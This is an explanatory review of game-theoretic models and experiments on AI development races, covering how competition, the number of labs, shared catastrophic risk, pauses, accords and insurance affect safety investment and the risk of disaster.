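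The contest's share of the gap between 75% and 6% depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap if he removes it first, and 39% if he first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates. The average is 65%. When the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the neglected hazard becomes the larger cause.

These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. He then chooses κ to produce that share, which attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the neglected hazard can't explain. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

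Adding labs increases the danger here too, although each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Two labs would spend 11% on research and run a 53% risk, while four or five would spend the maximum of 95% and run an 81% risk.

Two of the models differ on what a single cautious firm can achieve. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, according to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's calibration, if one lab adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

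In Gan's model, open source does as well as the common rule as long as every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research moves every lab forward, so each takes the full hazard into account. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave out private work and can be read by foreign rivals. A delay restores part of the contest because the publishing lab keeps its lead until the release.

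Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, each company is meant to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's set-up, since the labs choose only their research share and the accord does not restrict it.

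The accord could still reduce risk by making labs invest more in safety. It sets no figure for labs' safety share, but if it raised every lab's share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would increase their research share to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common rule on speed with the same 25% safety share would lower the risk to 4.1%.

### Does a worse disaster slow the race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to race. Two players decide whether to deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It is safe with probability p, and otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first expects

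pV − (1 − p)D − I,

and the one who waits expects −(1 − p)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and a player prefers to deploy first whenever V is larger than I/p. With I = 1 and p = 0.5, that means any V above 2. If D = 10, deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 12. For any V between 2 and 12, each player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, and a larger D only widens this range. The probability of disaster does not cancel, however. If p falls to 0.25, the players wait until V reaches 4.

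In *Racing to Ruin*, greater danger makes the firms stop earlier. At γ = 1, doubling the starting hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the ceiling from 3.5 to 1.7. The total risk at the ceiling falls from 78% to 63%, so the firms more than offset the extra danger. At a starting hazard of 0.8, they stop immediately.

The contrast arises partly because Tan varies the size of the loss while Fudenberg and Koh vary its likelihood, but the most important difference is in what they assume happens when one player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, so waiting leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the player who waited would expect zero. The threshold would then be the point at which deployment has a positive expected value, and it would rise with D. In *Racing to Ruin*, the rival sees the stop and stops too, which ends the danger. A larger loss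 would then also make the players stop earlier, because stopping would avoid it.

Fudenberg and Koh come closer to Tan's conclusion in an extension where the risk persists after both firms stop. In that case, raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect.

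## Experiments, company behaviour and the disputed assumptions

The models so far assume that developers understand their situation and choose whatever serves them best. To see how people behave in a race, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants, each of whom ran an imaginary company against one rival. In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps. They also earn points:

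| Points per round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. Whoever has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each. A player who wins or ties can still suffer a setback and lose everything they earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers always keep their points.

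### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time after the first round whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. They also expected people who like risk to choose Unsafe more often. They measured this preference before the race by having each participant pick one of six gambles, from a sure payment to a wide spread, but the choice did not predict how participants played.

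The payoffs may explain why the higher maximum made no difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A single Unsafe move wins the race outright and raises the total to 110.4 points, but carries a setback risk of 6.7% in one group and 10% in the other. The expected earnings are therefore 103 and 99 points, so both groups had almost the same incentive to make the first Unsafe move. As in the 2013 model, decisiveness is infinite, so a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

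Participants with a 10% maximum chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the first two behaved, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. The difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant once they control for nationality and other characteristics.

Their more interesting results come from analyses they had not planned. In their fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In simpler models, the figure was 2.3 or 2.4, whatever the player's own last move. In the type of model they had registered in advance, it was only 1.3, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

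The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. Among players who had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result is barely significant and disappears if the model leaves out first-round choices. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe again slightly more often. Fear of falling behind is also not needed to explain why trailing players would choose Unsafe. A player who expects to lose earns 1.4 points more per round from Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and loses nothing by it because only winners suffer setbacks.

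The biggest difference from the theory is that a setback in the experiment does not affect the rival's earnings, whereas a disaster in the models of AI races harms everyone. Participants therefore never had to weigh a danger to others or worry about a careless rival winning. The experiment can show whether people copy a rival's haste, but not whether a shared risk would slow them down.

Researchers have run laboratory contests without a safety choice for longer than contests with one. According to the survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, players in Tullock contests usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts, sometimes so much that they lose money on average. Possible reasons include mistakes, the pleasure of winning and a wish to do better than others. Mistakes should become rarer with practice, but the other two would act like extra enmity, so a model that counts only profits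 would underestimate how much developers rush. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite tournament experiments in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize. These experiments do not establish how a company board would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but it almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when the maximum risk was high. People's choices changed far less with the risk.

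People also responded less sharply to rising risk than theory predicted. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, players imitate whichever of four simple strategies earns most. At its main setting, as Pham and colleagues reconstruct it, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time as the maximum risk rises. It fits the human data best when imitation is so weak that strategies spread almost at random.

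Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model shows the steady rise that "Racing to the Precipice" usually predicts, but adding players also changed the points on offer and lengthened the instructions, so this is a poor test of the prediction. How the company's executive was described to the model had a far larger effect, with Unsafe play 51 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious.

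A model can also play plausibly without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not establish whether the seven models made similar errors.

### Company behaviour

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would prefer to slow down if everyone did so together. Employees of leading AI companies later signed an open letter that, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that the world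 may at some point need to pace AI progress.

Such statements do not show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a firm would prefer a joint pause to a joint race in both games. The games differ in what a firm would do if its rivals had already stopped, and no company has yet faced that choice.

Some proposals would take the choice away from the companies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. In models where more rivals make a race more dangerous, spreading power could increase the risk. The plan puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, though the AI Futures Project says it may be good in practice to start with domestic rules. Such rules would restrain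 rivals within one country but not their competitors abroad.

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, but they are hard to interpret. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to follow a company that credibly slows down, while Gan expects them to slow only a little. If one company postponed a model and a rival then did the same, outsiders could not tell whether the rival was following its lead, had similar safety worries or was short of computing power. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would have to compare similar companies with similar technology but different numbers of rivals. There are only a handful of leading developers, and their number, the power of their systems and the political pressure on them have all changed together over the past few years. Companies also decide what to publish, and they have more reason to announce that they delayed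 a model than to disclose that they skipped a test.

### How much the winner takes

In the race models, losers get little or nothing, or losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

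They also doubt that anyone could build such a lead. Followers can train their systems on the outputs of a leader's model. States with large intelligence services can steal the model itself, because AI companies' security is not good enough to stop them. A country that expects to lose might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the question is open, because AI systems that speed up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old rate. Developers also act on their beliefs, so one that expects the winner to take everything will race as if that were true.

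Making it easier for rivals to catch up has mixed effects on safety. Losing becomes less serious, which lowers enmity and, in the 2013 model, makes teams more careful. But when rivals catch up through theft, dangerous systems spread to more developers. The contest models also leave out the possibility that a rival attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for an American superintelligence project, in which poor security lets rivals keep pace through spying, but good security gives them more reason to attack before the project is finished.

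Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. If they are right, the size of the prize and the risk of disaster rise together, so a model that varies one and holds the other fixed may leave out their interaction.

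### Whether racing is always the best reply

According to Katzke and Futerman, states that understand the danger are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine.

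In another example from the same paper, a state needs much more trust in its rival before it will hold back. The state thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% risk that its rival builds it. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that its rival would too. The paper's case for mutual inspection is therefore stronger than its case that states would trust each other without it.

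The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* compares building superintelligence alone with a joint pause. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the harm from a disaster and p its probability, with a joint pause worth zero. Building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, so a state prefers to stop with its rival when

p > W/(W + D).

The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. How bad losing is does not affect the threshold, because a state can't lose if its rival has really stopped. Fear of losing matters only if the state doubts that its rival will stop, in which case the fear makes that doubt harder to overcome.

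Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their model of a contest between two states. When the winner takes everything, m = 10 and the states are equal, both race if C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they can sustain a joint pause, but each pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

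The results change when one state is far ahead. Suppose the leader would win 95% of the time if both paused. It then pauses at any C above zero, even if the laggard races, because it has little to gain from going faster. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing against a paused leader, and it does so unless C is at least 3.9. A joint pause between unequal states therefore depends on how much the laggard fears a catastrophe.

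Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and the Bletchley summit on AI safety and President Biden's executive order on AI, both in 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Growing concern does not show that a government puts C above 1.6, let alone 8.9. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

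Tan's model reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that the rival deploys its AI anyway, so the disagreement is largely about whether states can verify that a rival has stopped.

### Whether safety only slows a developer down

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. But customers may prefer safer products, and courts may make careless companies pay. If better sales recover half of the score lost to safety, the equilibrium safety level doubles when no team knows its own or any other team's capability. For five teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, it rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%.

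*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that build products on another firm's language model and pay for accidents such as bad legal advice from a chatbot. In this market, competition encourages safety. For example, suppose two companies have similar products (a substitutability of 0.8 in Tsoy's formula) and costs of 0.40 per unit, and customers would pay at most 1. If one company's safety work cuts its costs to 0.35, its profit before paying for that work rises by 30%, while its rival's falls by 11%. If both make the same cut, each gains only 17%. Each company therefore invests more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because part of its gain comes at the other's expense.

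The supplier of the language model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety work helps every company that uses the model, but its fees capture only part of the benefit, so it may invest too little. Tsoy also analyses only everyday accidents and excludes catastrophes, which are the main concern of the race models.

Trout (2025) similarly argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets add to the pressure from liability law when accidents are small or harm a company's own customers, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. Liability is also limited because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a firm worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, others bear at least 90% of the loss.

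Trout proposes requiring leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. This insurer could inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a larger insurance market but did not fund the article. Insurance can make companies less careful by covering their losses, so the proposal works only if the insurer's checks increase care by more than the coverage reduces it.

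Customers and courts therefore give developers good reason to prevent visible and fairly common failures, but much less reason to take precautions against a disaster that has never happened. Those are the precautions a developer in a hurry is most likely to skip.

### Whether rivals agree on the danger

In most of the models, all players share the same estimate of the risk and of the harm a disaster would do. Developers disagree about both. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is not zero. Under the formula in that post, someone who puts the risk at 10% would join a pause if a disaster were more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but someone who puts it at 2% would join only if a disaster were more than 49 times as bad.

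Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs as a gap in their model, but their formulas can be applied to this case. Suppose two states are equal except that the first estimates C at 5 and the second at 1. The second races whatever the first does, so the first, which would have joined a pause, races too. If the first estimated C at 9, it would pause alone. Its rival would then win 82% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 15% to 12%.

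The developer least worried about the danger may also be the most likely to lead, because it spends the least on precautions. Trout notes that young industries full of venture-backed start-ups tend to attract overconfident founders, who would underestimate the danger more than most.

Two equal states that disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be (C) can still pause together, as long as both estimates are above the threshold and each state can see that the other has stopped. For example, if one puts C at 2 and the other at 8, each would pause if the other did. Shared test results could raise the less worried state's estimate above the threshold, but they could also reveal how close the race is, which makes developers less careful when decisiveness is high.
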